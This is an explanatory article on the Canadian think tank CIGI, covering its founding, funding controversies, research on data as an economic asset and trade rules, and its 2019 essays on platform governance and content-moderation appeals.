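# CIGI's research on platform governance and data governance, and the Big Tech podcast

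## What CIGI is and why it turned to data and platforms

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) is a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, that studies how countries make rules together. Jim Balsillie founded it in 2001, when he was chairman and co-chief executive of Research In Motion, which made the BlackBerry phone. Its early work dealt with the world economy and international institutions. From 2018 it published essays and papers on who should control data and how governments should regulate digital platforms. CIGI senior fellow Taylor Owen hosted *Big Tech*, a podcast on similar subjects. Artificial intelligence (AI) has since become a large part of CIGI's programme.

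### From the G20 to the internet

CIGI began on July 30, 2001 as the New Economy Institute. According to the University of Waterloo, it took its present name a year later, when Balsillie announced C$30 million for it. A third of the money came from Mike Lazaridis, his co-chief executive, and the federal government made a matching donation in 2003. Balsillie said at the time that the people who succeed in a knowledge-based economy are those who can capitalize on the right information, an idea that returned in 2018. The first researchers, under the historian and former member of Parliament John English, mostly worked on other subjects.

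Their main cause was the G20. In the late 1990s it was a forum for the finance ministers and central bankers of large economies, and the Canadian politician Paul Martin wanted presidents and prime ministers to meet in the same format. *The G 20 at Leaders Level* (2003), a report by CIGI and the Centre for Global Studies, records the first in a series of meetings, held in Waterloo that October, where the two centres gathered authors to work out Martin's proposal. Leaders held their first G20 summit in Washington five years later.

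In its anniversary statement, CIGI (2021) claimed a role in laying the groundwork for this. Rohinton Medhora, then its president, was more modest in the reflections published with it. He wrote that one would be "hard pressed" to credit CIGI and its allies, since the financial crisis had forced the decision. In his account, they had answered questions of structure and scope in advance, so officials already knew the idea when they needed it. This is a plausible account of how a think tank can have influence, but it is hard to test.

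Medhora, who had been a vice-president at Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), led CIGI from 2012 to 2022, during its move into digital questions. Paul Samson, a federal official for nearly twenty-five years, succeeded him in September 2022.

CIGI's turn to data and platforms began with its work on internet governance. In January 2014, CIGI and Chatham House, the London institute of international affairs, launched the Global Commission on Internet Governance. Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden, chaired the 29-member commission, which included the political scientist Joseph Nye and the European legislator Marietje Schaake. A research network wrote about 50 papers for the commission, and CIGI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed more than 23,000 internet users in 24 countries and territories.

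The Global Commission on Internet Governance presented its conclusions at a ministerial meeting of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in June 2016. *One Internet* (2016), its report, described three possible futures: crime, surveillance and clumsy regulation could break the network, its gains could go to a minority, or it could keep growing and benefit nearly everyone. To reach the third, the commissioners wanted governments, companies and citizens to agree on a "social compact". They argued that data should flow freely across borders and that governments should not require back doors in encryption. They warned in particular against data localization, or laws that require companies to keep data inside a country, and estimated that a splintered network could cost national economies more than one percent of output a year. The report discussed companies as "digital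 gatekeepers" in only one of its many chapters.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, backed many of the recommendations, including limits on mass surveillance and new data protection laws for countries without them. But it found the commissioners vague where they disagreed. They set out both sides on whether online services should reveal how their algorithms work, but did little more than call for further study. EFF also doubted that a universal compact was realistic when so many states were building borders online.

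Fen Osler Hampson, who had co-directed the Commission, reviewed the project for CIGI in *Improving Internet Governance* (Hampson, 2018), a report to IDRC, one of its funders. He judged the project highly successful overall but conceded that its effect on policy was hard to demonstrate, and that the Commission "at times chased issues rather than leading the pack". The research papers drew more than 81,000 page views, but nearly 38,000 of those came from search advertising for a single paper. Hampson advised later projects to watch their scope, because "all of Internet governance" was probably too much for one.

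### The argument about intangibles

The work CIGI began in 2018 had a narrower subject and a different concern. Balsillie gave the fullest short account of that concern in November, in a speech to statisticians at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). His starting point was that wealth had moved from physical assets to intangibles, such as data, software, patents and brands. In *Why We Need a Second Bretton Woods Gathering*, Balsillie (2018) put intangibles at 16 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in 1976 and almost 90 percent by 2018.

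A carmaker has to buy steel and pay workers for every additional car, but once a software company has written a program, it can serve another million customers for almost nothing. If it also learns from their data, its product improves as it grows. The leader therefore tends to take most of the market. Balsillie believes this reverses the usual case for free trade, because opening a market to goods brings in competitors, while opening it to intangibles lets the leader extend its lead.

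He then applied the point to trade agreements. Older agreements lowered barriers to goods, but recent ones, he argued, mainly extend protection for intellectual property and data. He called them "asset value protection agreements", a term he borrowed from the economist Dan Ciuriak. A country that owns few such assets pays rent to those that own many. Ciuriak made the same point about Canada in *The New Economy Series* (2021), a Canada School of Public Service lecture for federal civil servants. He compared the country to a Monopoly player who goes round the board, collects $200 and pays rent on everybody else's property. According to a slide in the lecture, Canada invested about 2.6 percent of its national output in intangibles in 2017, compared with about 5.5 percent in the United States.

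From this Balsillie concluded that the world needed a "second Bretton Woods". The first Bretton Woods conference, in 1944, created the IMF and the World Bank for an economy of factories and goods. Meanwhile, China, the United States and the European Union were each writing data rules to suit themselves, and small open economies had no strategy. The summary in the IMF's *Measuring Intangible Assets (IP & Data)* (2018) lists four things he wanted a new system to settle together: national security, fair access to the new factors of production, the protection of privacy and democracy, and compliance with existing trade commitments.

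The stock-market figures support less of this than they seem to. Analysts calculate intangible value by subtracting a company's physical assets from its market value, so the remainder includes brands, patents, expected profits and investors' optimism as well as data. In the series that CIGI showed to civil servants, the intangible share rose from 17 percent in 1975 to 68 percent in 1995 and 91 percent in 2019, so more than two thirds of the increase happened before Google or Facebook existed. The figures show that physical assets explain little of what large American companies are worth, but not how much of the rest is data. The claims about concentration and trade therefore depend on the argument about costs.

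The speech also marks a change of mind about openness since *One Internet*. The commissioners had treated the free flow of data as something to defend against governments. Two years later, the chair of CIGI's board described open data flows as a policy that Washington pushed in support of "Silicon Valley superstar firms".

### Two kinds of rules

The terms "platform governance" and "data governance" recur throughout the work that followed, and people often use them loosely. A platform is a digital service, such as a social network, search engine or online marketplace, that connects users and sets the terms on which they interact. Platform governance means both the rules that platforms make for their users and the public rules on content, data and competition that platforms must follow. Data governance means the rules and institutions that decide who may collect, use, share and profit from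 data.

When a social network removes a user's post about a vaccine, it raises questions of platform governance, such as whether the rule was clear, whether the user can appeal, and whether the law should have a say. These questions belong to the part of platform governance called content moderation, which covers a platform's decisions to remove, demote, label or leave up what users post. The same network also records which articles the user reads and uses that record to sell advertising. This raises questions of data governance, such as whether the user agreed, whether the company may combine the record with data from elsewhere, and who should share in the income. These questions arise even for people who have never posted.

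Platform governance and data governance overlap. A law against targeting advertisements at children belongs to both because it is a rule about data that binds platforms. But data governance also applies where no platform is involved. In the civil servants' lecture, Ciuriak mentioned sensors in pipelines and chips in tractors and refrigerators.

### People and dates

Five people come up repeatedly. Taylor Owen, a professor at McGill University in Montreal, works on media and technology policy and hosted *Big Tech*. Robert Fay, a former public servant who was once special assistant to Mark Carney, directed CIGI's research on the digital economy and proposed a Digital Stability Board to coordinate countries' rules for digital technology. Susan Ariel Aaronson, of George Washington University, studies how trade agreements treat data. Dan Ciuriak, a former deputy chief economist of Canada's foreign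 ministry, joined CIGI in 2016. Heidi Tworek, a historian at the University of British Columbia, writes about how governments, past and present, have tried to regulate new media.

The main events from 2018 run as follows:

- February 2018: Ciuriak (2018) published a CIGI paper on the data-driven economy and the problems of governing it.
- Spring 2018: CIGI put out a series of essays on data strategy. In its introduction to them, CIGI's *Data Governance in the Digital Age* (2018), it asked who would share in the benefits of data and which institutions would govern it.
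- November 2018: Balsillie spoke at the IMF.
- 2019: CIGI published its essays on platforms. In July it laid off 21 people after losing a provincial grant.
- 2020: CIGI adopted a new five-year plan with a smaller budget. With the organisation Reset it set up the Global Platform Governance Network, a forum of civil servants, legislative staff and regulators.
- September 2022: Samson became president.
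- 2025: During Canada's presidency of the G7, CIGI ran Think7, the group of think tanks that advises the G7 governments. AI and quantum technology stood first among the four themes of CIGI's *T7 Communiqué* (2025).
- June 2026: Canada released a national AI strategy. Marijan, in *Canada's AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy*, criticised it in CIGI's newsletter for largely overlooking international security.

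The programmes that CIGI now lists include the Global AI Risks Initiative, on the international governance of severe risks from advanced AI.

### Balsillie's money and CIGI's independence

CIGI names the governments of Canada and Ontario and Balsillie as its supporters, as in the credits of a report by Hilt (2025). Government support has proved less dependable than Balsillie's. In 2019 Ontario cancelled a ten-year, C$30 million agreement that funded CIGI's international law programme. *Waterloo think-tank lays off more than 20 employees* (Banger, 2019) put the loss at about a fifth of CIGI's income. A provincial spokesperson said that Ontario had stopped funding all think tanks, according to The Varsity's *Mowat Centre to close following cancellation of funding by Ontario government* (2019), so the decision does not look like a reprisal. In January 2020 CIGI cut 11 more posts and reduced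 its annual budget from about C$12 million to C$8 million. It had about C$175 million in assets the previous summer, so it was never close to having to shut down. The cuts cannot explain CIGI's turn to digital questions, because its first data essays came out before them.

The best-documented complaint about Balsillie's influence is older and concerns universities. In 2011 York University in Toronto agreed to a C$60 million programme in international law, funded half by Balsillie through CIGI and half by Ontario. It would have paid for ten research chairs and twenty graduate scholarships. According to *Ontario Universities Face Censure Over Ties To Think-Tank Run By Rim Co-Founder* (Tedesco, 2012), a five-member committee with two members from CIGI was to establish the chairs and their research plans, and its decisions had to be unanimous, so CIGI could block any of them. The Canadian Association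 of University Teachers (CAUT) threatened to censure York, as well as the University of Waterloo and Wilfrid Laurier University, which run the Balsillie School of International Affairs jointly with CIGI.

CIGI's spokesperson, Fred Kuntz, told Inside Higher Ed that it respected academic freedom. By then York had removed CIGI's veto over hiring from the shortlist, and the revised contract sent disputes about the shortlist itself to outside scholars, whose decision would bind both sides. Kuntz cited the Balsillie School as proof of CIGI's good conduct, but James Turk, CAUT's executive director, alleged that CIGI had forced out the school's director for dissenting. The two universities contested the charge of interference. Turk objected to any donor having a formal say in academic decisions, whatever the donor's politics. Professors at York's law school voted overwhelmingly against the partnership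 on April 2, 2012, and the university dropped it, according to CAUT's *York scraps CIGI deal*. CAUT gave Waterloo and Laurier six months, Brown (2012) reported.

The risk to the research on data and platforms is less formal. Balsillie campaigns on the same questions that CIGI studies. According to the biography on EPIC's *Jim Balsillie* page, he chairs both CIGI's board and the Council of Canadian Innovators, which lobbies for Canadian technology companies, and his private office invests in such companies. At the IMF he called for governments to screen foreign takeovers for the loss of patents and data. That may be good policy, but it would also suit many of the council's members, and it carries more weight from the chair of a research institute than from the head of a trade association.

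CIGI prints a notice in its publications that the opinions are the authors' own and not necessarily those of CIGI or its board. The notice applies to an author's conclusions but not to CIGI's decisions about which subjects to fund and whom to appoint, which a founder's preferences would be more likely to influence. Some of the material is certainly shared. The civil servants' lecture contained the same comparison that Balsillie had used at the IMF, of five technology companies worth about $4 trillion with only $225 billion in tangible assets. But Balsillie has also drawn on the researchers' ideas, and he credited Ciuriak by name for the account of trade agreements and for much of what he said about foreign investment.

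## Data as an economic asset and a subject of trade rules

CIGI grouped its 2018 essays on data strategy, *Data Governance in the Digital Age*, into five sections. The first set out the case for a Canadian national data strategy and the economics behind it. A section on industry covered health data and smart cities. Two others dealt with the balance between privacy and commercial value, and with domestic policy, including an essay on whether official statistics could still measure a digital economy. The last covered international policy, including how trade agreements should deal with data.

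Dan Ciuriak wrote about the economics of data, and Susan Ariel Aaronson wrote about trade in the data used in AI. Both later wrote longer papers, and most of CIGI's case about data rests on them. That case has four premises: data can serve many users without running out, it gains value in large pools, the owners of those pools therefore gain a lasting advantage, and trade treaties can restrict a country's choices before it has worked out its own rules.

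### Why data favours large holders

Economists call data non-rival because many people can use it at once without using it up. For example, a mapmaker, an insurer and a city planner can all use the same record of how a thousand people drive to work. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* describes data as "infinitely usable".

This is a reason to share data widely, but a company can keep its records to itself. *The Economics and Implications of Data*, an IMF paper, calls this property partial excludability. In the model in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, a firm that owns data may do best by overusing it and sharply limiting what it shares with others.

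Ciuriak (2025), in *Enterprise Value and the Value of Data*, compares pooled data to a Georges Seurat painting made of some 220,000 dots, in which no dot means anything until the others surround it. Each new record can be compared with all the existing ones, so a hundred records form 4,950 pairs and a thousand form almost half a million. But most comparisons turn up nothing, so value need not grow nearly as fast as the number of pairs.

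Ciuriak then discusses the loop Balsillie had described at the IMF, in which a product that learns from its users improves as it grows. Companies act as if they believe in it. *Digital Trade* (Ciuriak 2018) gives the example of Baidu, a Chinese company that offered its self-driving car software free in exchange for the data the cars would generate. Ciuriak argues that a rival can invent its way around a patent but cannot overcome a lack of data that way.

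In 2018 he reasonably called this a hypothesis. He cited figures for 893 American industries, in which the top four firms' average share of revenue rose from 26 percent in 1997 to 32 percent in 2012. But he also dated the data-driven economy to the 2010s, so most of that rise came before it. There is also evidence against the hypothesis in *A Future Built on Data* (Aaronson 2022), which cites researchers who found that neither the United States nor China had a general advantage in data, and that policies to make data available might matter more than the amount. The loop is convincing for search engines and maps, but how far it extends to other industries is an open question.

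### Is data "treaty-ready"?

Ciuriak's best-known argument was that governments did not know enough about data to write binding international rules for it. He based this on the history of patents. In the industrial era, countries could watch how patent and copyright rules worked elsewhere and then choose which treaties to join. From 1989, trade agreements began to make such protection compulsory. Canada accepted this reluctantly at first and later as a matter of course, although Ciuriak doubts that it benefited a country with few patents. He feared that data rules would become compulsory in the same way, only faster, because hardly anyone had yet tried them out.

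He had in mind two clauses of the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement among Pacific countries. One reads: "Each Party shall allow the cross-border transfer of information by electronic means". The other stops a government from requiring companies to use or locate computers in its territory as a condition of doing business there. A government can depart from the first clause for a "legitimate public policy objective", but only if the measure does not discriminate arbitrarily, serve as a disguised trade barrier or restrict transfers more than the objective requires.

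An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. An American company runs a free route-planning app from California, and two million Canadians use it. The company sells nothing in Canada, but it uses records of its Canadian users' journeys to improve software that it sells to American delivery firms. This raises its annual profit by US$5 per Canadian user, or US$10 million in all. If investors value the company at 20 times its annual profit, the Canadian journeys account for US$200 million of its market value. Canada's trade statistics record no import of the app, because Canadians paid nothing for it, and no export of the data, because the company paid nothing for it.

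Ciuriak calls this barter, and points out that its value shows up only in the company's market value. *The value of data in digital-based business models* (2022), an OECD working paper, similarly notes that firms' use of data appears neither in macroeconomic statistics nor in their contracts with customers.

Suppose that Canada has signed the TPP clauses and later wants the company to keep a copy of the journeys on Canadian servers, where local developers could use it. The company could still send the data abroad, since copying it doesn't remove the original. But the clauses restrict governments from requiring local computers, so Canada would have to argue that helping its own developers is a legitimate objective and not protectionism. It might decide not to make the rule because it could lose a dispute, which lawyers call regulatory chill. When Canada's negotiators accepted the clauses,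 the only figure they had for the value of what they were conceding was a zero in the trade statistics.

Canada's loss is less certain than Ciuriak suggests when he describes free-flow clauses as giving up a claim to valuable assets without compensation. The users received an app, and each journey on its own was worth almost nothing to anyone. The US$10 million exists because the company had software and customers. Canada is poorer only if a Canadian firm could have earned something similar from the same journeys.

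### Where Aaronson disagrees

In *Data Is Different, So Policymakers Should Pay Close Attention to Its Governance*, Aaronson agrees that ordinary trade rules fit data badly. Millions of people can download the same song within moments, so officials struggle to identify the import and the export. Many transfers also involve no sale. She also wants countries to settle their domestic policy before they negotiate.

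But she does not accept that data is simply capital, and she finds the other usual comparisons incomplete too. Unlike data, oil runs out, and only one person can burn a given barrel. Treating data as labour explains why people who supply it unpaid have so little bargaining power, and treating it as property has at least influenced legislation. She objects, though, that none of these comparisons reflects the fact that personal data is a by-product of thinking, acting and living.

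For Ciuriak, the harm is to a country that gives away an asset, while for Aaronson it is to a person who loses control of information about themselves. She describes an agreement under which Zimbabwe would send a database of its citizens' faces to CloudWalk, a Chinese start-up that wanted to train its facial recognition on a wider range of people. By Ciuriak's reasoning, Zimbabwe may have sold the data for too little. Aaronson worries more that Zimbabwe's government could use the resulting system to watch its citizens, which keeping the database in the country would not prevent.

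Ciuriak uses the "Great Firewall", China's system of internet controls, to show what a country can gain by restricting data: Tencent and Alibaba each came to be worth about US$500 billion in a market largely closed to foreigners. Aaronson, by contrast, lists censorship and filtering among the practices that trade negotiators may need to define and regulate as distortions.

In 2018, Ciuriak advised Canada to be careful about signing agreements. In *The Data-Driven Economy*, Ciuriak (2019) called for policies to retain data and the intellectual property that comes from it, but acknowledged that Canada would have to design them around the free-flow commitments it had already made. Aaronson wants a better international agreement, one that would give people more control over their data, spell out when a government may restrict transfers, name the practices that distort trade and limit retaliation.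 She suggests that countries may need a body like the International Labour Organization, which set common standards for working conditions, to reconcile their different approaches.

### Strategies, standards and a new agency

CIGI's authors most often recommended a national data strategy as the remedy, meaning a government's plan for how a country will collect, share, protect and profit from data. For *A Future Built on Data*, Aaronson looked for such plans in 51 countries and the European Union. She found ten, from Australia, China, the EU, Germany, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

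All ten governments wanted to improve skills, and eight encouraged open public data. Six hoped for a competitive advantage, and five had policies that favoured domestic producers. Only two planned to share the benefits of data internationally as a public good. Aaronson writes in her summary that all ten also aimed to expand the scale of their data, but her comparison table lists only two as seeking economies of scale. She based her finding that seven governments made trust an objective on a search for words such as "trust" and "reliable", so it measures what they promised.

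CIGI's *A national data strategy for Canada* (2018) set out the key elements of such a strategy, but four years later Canada had none. The United States, whose companies lead the industry, had none either. Aaronson concedes that national data strategies are not essential and that it was too early to judge whether they worked.

Michel Girard, a CIGI senior fellow, worked on a more practical obstacle to sharing data, the lack of common standards. If one hospital records a patient's weight in pounds and another in kilograms, or if they define an "admission" differently, nobody can safely combine their records. In *Standards for the Digital Economy* (2019), he proposed common standards for collecting, providing access to and analysing data, which particular sectors could adopt. Even with such standards, organizations would still need a reason to share their data.

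In *Could a Global “Wicked Problems Agency” Incentivize Data Sharing?*, Aaronson (2023) proposed paying for data that could help with "wicked" problems, ones like climate change that cross borders and that nobody knows how to solve without creating further problems. A global agency would rent the data from companies and governments, protect it, analyse it in the cloud and train people in the methods. She preferred payment to the voluntary schemes that companies already run, because executives can drop those when business is bad. She also saw a drawback to compulsion, citing a theoretical study in which forced sharing increased competition in a secondary market but weakened the original company's incentive to innovate.

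The proposal leaves the hardest problems unresolved. Aaronson calls the protection and anonymisation of personal data "a big if", and she sets aside the national security concerns that make many governments unwilling to share data. The agency would also have to agree on a rent for data, which has no established price. Companies may not know what data they have. According to a leaked document that she quotes, Facebook's staff could not say with confidence how its systems used data.

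### The case for letting data move

Many companies outside the technology industry depend on moving data abroad, for instance to run their payroll or analyse their sales. Aaronson warns that restrictions on these transfers reduce access to information and can hold back growth, productivity and innovation, at home and elsewhere. They also raise costs for companies that sell in several markets with different rules. The Global Commission on Internet Governance took a similar position in *One Internet*.

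Some figures in this debate do not measure the cost of requiring companies to store data domestically. Aaronson reports estimates that internet shutdowns cost India about US$3 billion between 2012 and 2017. A localization law could cost far less than a shutdown because people can stay online while the servers move.

Governments often keep data at home for security, but storing it abroad can also protect it. Ciuriak himself mentions that Estonia keeps a backup on servers in Luxembourg. Data kept at home also does not necessarily belong to the public in practice. Aaronson says China, Russia and India have justified such policies as data protection without clear rules on how the state itself may use the data. She thinks the policies may be moving power from companies to governments.

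Ciuriak replies that consumers everywhere benefit from digital services roughly in proportion, but the industries and their profits are concentrated in a few countries. A country that mostly pays for these services could therefore object to free data flows even if they raised world output. Developing countries have declined to negotiate on free flows until they can control their own data. The EU promises free flows in trade agreements only to partners that adequately protect personal data, though Aaronson notes that qualifying is slow and expensive for poorer governments.

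The best support for Ciuriak's caution came from a change in US policy. The United States had promoted rules for the free flow of data since 1997 and had done more than any other country to write them. Aaronson (2024) recounts in *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI* that in late 2023 it withdrew its support for certain provisions on data flows, encryption and source code because it wanted room to regulate its own technology giants. It now doubted that the rules' exceptions were wide enough.

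Ciuriak's later work, however, weakens the case for a small country to keep its data to itself. In 2025 he warned that small open economies may lack the scale to profit from data, and that collecting it below a critical size may not recover its cost and could lower productivity. China could build giant companies in a protected market because it had hundreds of millions of users. Canada would more likely end up with a pool of data too small to matter, which is an argument for sharing data with other countries on agreed terms.

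### Putting a value on data

The 2018 essays said little about how to measure the value of data. CIGI returned to this question in November 2023, when it held a conference with the International Association for Research in Income and Wealth. Researchers presented 19 papers there, according to CIGI's *The valuation of data*. An essay series, *The Role of Governance in Unleashing the Value of Data*, followed in 2024.

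Statistical agencies in Canada, the Netherlands and the United States have experimented with valuing data by adding up its costs. *Valuing Data* (Sargent and Denniston 2023) reviews these experiments and the alternatives. If the company in the invented example spent US$1 million collecting and storing the Canadian journeys, the data would be worth US$1 million under the cost method, even though it brings in US$10 million of profit every year. Ciuriak compares the method to the old theory that a product's value comes from the labour that went into it.

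Another method estimates what the free services are worth to the people who use them. In his view, this has the opposite fault, because it values individuals' separate records, when the money comes from pooling them.

Published estimates for data range from one to three percent of GDP. Ciuriak calculates that in the United States, the extra profits, or rents, from using data add more than two percent of GDP to the investment counted in official figures. These profits recur every year, so if investors valued them at 20 times their yearly amount, a multiple chosen only for illustration, they would support a stock-market value of about 40 percent of GDP. In his most recent paper, *The Economics of the Data-driven Economy and the Demand for Antitrust* (2026), Ciuriak links the same economics to the revival of competition law.

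Robert Fay drew a more political lesson from the series in *To Unleash the True Value of Data, We Need Better Governance* (2024). He argued that data has no fixed value, because its worth depends on what someone can do with it, and rules on privacy, competition and intellectual property determine that. He wanted more use of data trusts and cooperatives, which manage data on behalf of a group, and he pointed to China's local data exchanges as a way of finding prices. Ciuriak feared that trade agreements left governments too little freedom, whereas Fay found that they left too much room for interpretation. Fay thought new international institutions might be necessary, and had already proposed one, the Digital Stability Board.

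Aaronson's contribution to the series applied the argument to AI. In *Data Minefield* (2018), she had already said that no country could regulate AI alone, because developers build it on data from many countries. By 2024 she could cite chatbots, which developers train on data they collect or own and on text scraped from the web. People whose work or personal details are in the scraped text have often not consented, and outsiders cannot check whether the text is accurate, complete or representative of the world.

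Governments were nonetheless writing AI rules that contained little about data. Aaronson counted 76 uses of the word "data" in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but the order did little more than call for protecting personal data and intellectual property. China had gone furthest, requiring developers to use lawful sources, obtain consent for personal data and improve the quality of their training data.

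She concludes that governing AI well requires governing its data. This is persuasive for privacy, copyright and bias, where the harm starts with the data, but less so for the misuse of a system trained on lawful text. Her suggestion that bad data could lead users to lose trust and turn to other methods is speculation.

Aaronson's demands also conflict with each other. Representative training data requires transfers from all over the world, but consent and national security give people and governments grounds to refuse. She recognizes this conflict and wants common international rules to address it, but she reports that the leading AI powers were not pushing for them.

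### The rules in late 2026

At the World Trade Organization (WTO), 71 members began working towards rules on electronic commerce in 2017, and about 90 were taking part by 2024. In July 2024 they agreed on a "stabilized text". According to Aaronson, it had language on personal data but no binding rule on the free flow of data, and nothing on AI. Negotiators left out the free-flow commitment, which Ciuriak considered premature, more because the large powers disagreed than because of any conclusion about whether data was ready for treaty rules.

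Canada had meanwhile made such commitments in regional agreements. The TPP clauses survived in its successor, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which eleven countries concluded without the United States. The Canada–United States–Mexico Agreement (CUSMA), which replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement, has a chapter on digital trade. Aaronson explains that it bars governments from demanding that companies disclose their source code, among other things. When the three countries announced the deal in 2018, Aaronson complained in *Canada has shown leadership on data* that Canada's trade policy did not match its approach to regulating data.

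CUSMA came up for review on July 1, 2026. The three governments could extend it for another 16 years or continue under annual reviews for up to a decade (Global News, *What happens to CUSMA on July 1?*). The United States declined to extend it, citing the deal's "shortcomings" (Van Dyk, 2026, *U.S. rejects CUSMA renewal, triggers annual review process, cites deal’s ‘shortcomings’*). But the agreement stays in force until 2036 (Mendoza, 2026, *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*), so its digital chapter still binds Canada.

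Canada can ask for changes to that chapter at each annual review, but so can the United States, which, Mendoza reports, now charges a 50 percent tariff on about US$20 billion of Canadian goods. Even if CUSMA lapsed, the CPTPP would still require Canada to let data flow freely between it and its partners in that agreement.

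## Governing platforms: the 2019 essays and the proposals that followed

While its authors argued about data in trade agreements, CIGI examined how to govern the companies that collect much of that data. On October 29, 2019, it published *Models for Platform Governance*, a collection of 15 essays with an introduction by Taylor Owen.

CIGI convened the series to support the International Grand Committee, an informal group of legislators who wanted countries to regulate social media together. The committee began in November 2018, when representatives of eight countries joined a British parliamentary committee to discuss disinformation and privacy, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *The International Grand Committee on Platform Governance*. It met in Ottawa in May 2019 and in Dublin on November 7, nine days after the essays appeared. Legislators from 19 countries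 attended at least one meeting. CIGI brought scholars to the Dublin meeting, and Owen hoped the committee would become the place where countries worked out a common approach.

### Owen's case for joining up policy

Owen argued that two decades of light regulation had moved public debate into privately owned spaces, which he compared to shopping malls. He blamed platforms for spreading unreliable information, abusing their market power and weakening elections. Governments had split these problems among departments working under different laws, and the resulting confusion slowed their response and made them more likely to let companies regulate themselves. He wanted governments to plan their rules on content, data and competition together.

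Gene Kimmelman, a former chief counsel in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, gave a good practical reason for this in his essay. One country may try to help new competitors by giving them access to a dominant platform's data, while another country's privacy law limits such transfers. Each rule makes sense alone, but the privacy law can block the access that was meant to help competitors. Kimmelman also wanted a specialist regulator to review every acquisition, however small, by a platform that other businesses cannot avoid using.

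Owen sorted 14 policies by the scale of action they needed and by their regulatory risk. Under national policies, each government legislates for itself and learns from the others. Coordination means that governments align their laws so that platforms face their combined market power, and collaboration means that they apply and enforce common standards. His ratings look like this when arranged as a grid:

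| Scale | Low risk | Moderate risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | Civic journalism; digital literacy | Limits on mergers and acquisitions | Content moderation |
| International coordination | Ad transparency; research | Identifying bots; modernized antitrust | Liability; data rights |
| International collaboration | Fair taxation | Cyber security against misinformation; data portability and interoperability | Algorithmic accountability |

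Ad transparency is low-risk because a platform can disclose who paid for a political ad, and whom it targeted, without removing it. Content moderation requires someone to decide which posts are harmful, and countries disagree about that.

Joan Donovan, one of Owen's contributors, wrote about 8chan, a message board where the alleged gunman in the El Paso shooting of August 2019 had posted a manifesto. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attack, dropped 8chan as a customer, and the site struggled to get back online. Donovan did not think such decisions should depend on a service provider's conscience. Until there were global rules, she thought platforms should follow the strictest national law on hate speech, such as Germany's. Pierre François Docquir, another contributor, saw the German law as a warning because it made companies apply criminal law under short deadlines and the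 threat of heavy fines, and left users little remedy when a company removed a post too hastily.

Owen's risk ratings also differ between his text and his table. The text lists stronger privacy rights among the steps with wide agreement and limited risk, but the table rates data rights as high-risk. He doesn't define "data rights," which may cover more than privacy. The text also treats limits on acquisitions as low-risk, while the table rates them as moderate. Owen said the table was not definitive, but the difference affects his argument because he blamed a lack of political will for governments' failure to take the low-risk steps. If new data rights are risky, some of that hesitation was reasonable.

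Sean McDonald questioned the approach of aiming rules at platforms. Companies can move functions into subsidiaries and contractors, so the rules may miss whoever makes the decision. He preferred digital trusts, in which trustees hold data, code or users' rights under a legal duty of loyalty that would survive a corporate reorganization.

### Who should hear a user's appeal?

Several of the essays dealt with the narrower problem that users whose posts are removed usually can't appeal to anyone outside the company. ARTICLE 19, a free-speech organization, had proposed "social media councils" to hear such appeals, and Docquir, who headed its media freedom programme, explained the plan. Platforms would join voluntarily and promise to follow a council's decisions in good faith, though they would not be legally bound by them. The council would apply international human rights law. If a platform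 removed a video of police violence as too graphic, for instance, the council could consider whether the removal was compatible with freedom of expression.

Docquir left open whether councils should decide individual cases like this one or only advise companies on their rules. He thought both kinds could coexist, with national councils that understood local language and politics and a global council that wrote a shared code. Companies could still set their own rules, though dominant companies would get less leeway. David Kaye, then the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of expression, had urged the industry in 2018 to create a similar body.

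Heidi Tworek cared more about who took part. She wanted councils that met regularly and included marginalized groups and organizations from across the political spectrum. Her example of what to avoid was the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, through which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube shared digital fingerprints of terrorist images. Outsiders could not tell how it defined terrorism, or what happened when one company disputed another's entry. The councils could also arrange access to data for researchers and discuss content moderators' working conditions.

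She was more open than Docquir to using the law. She described a range of arrangements, from pure self-regulation to statute, and her list of possible functions included fines and other powers to enforce a council's decisions. A company that ignored Docquir's council would suffer only embarrassment. But if a state agency enforces the decisions, the government gains some influence over speech, which the voluntary model was meant to prevent.

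Facebook had already designed a body of its own, the Oversight Board, and published its charter that September. The board would have 11 to 40 members and choose most of its own cases, and a trust with an irrevocable endowment would pay for it. Its rulings on individual posts would bind Facebook. On general policy it could only make recommendations, but Facebook would have to explain publicly why it accepted or rejected them. Kate Klonick, a law professor who wrote about the board for the series, thought this gave users more influence than they had ever had, but that the board would start to earn legitimacy only when Facebook followed it even though doing so went against the company's immediate interests. Tworek doubted that 40 people could understand cases from every country. Speed was also a problem. Hate-filled Facebook posts had accelerated the expulsion of the Rohingya from Myanmar, and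 a slow ruling would have come too late for them.

Later that November, Blayne Haggart, a political scientist at Brock University in Ontario, raised a more basic objection. Haggart (2019), in *Global platform governance and the internet-governance impossibility theorem*, adapted an argument the economist Dani Rodrik had made about world trade and finance. Haggart argues that democracy, national sovereignty and global platform governance cannot all fully coexist. If each country's voters decide, the rules will differ, and a single global set of rules would require some countries to go against their voters' wishes. A world democracy could in theory choose common rules, but states would then lose the final say.

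The Oversight Board failed this test because it was global but not democratic, and it left governments to accept a company's rules. Haggart also thought that Kaye's reliance on human rights law left the conflict unresolved. The same criticism applies to Docquir's councils, which also depend on that law, though less so if the councils are national. Because Haggart's theorem only rules out achieving every goal in full, it is a strong argument against a single world code for speech but a weak one against more modest cooperation. Haggart himself favoured French president Emmanuel Macron's idea of an agreement on basic democratic standards that would leave room for national differences.

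### The Digital Stability Board

Robert Fay took his model for platform governance from banking. Before 2008, governments had regulated a few very large banks lightly, trusting self-interest and reputation to restrain them. After the crash, the G20 turned a discussion group, the Financial Stability Forum, into the Financial Stability Board (FSB), with a stronger structure and a wider mandate. The FSB looks for weaknesses in the financial system, develops policies to address them and monitors whether its members carry them out. It isn't based on a treaty, so its members have to put the policies into effect at home.

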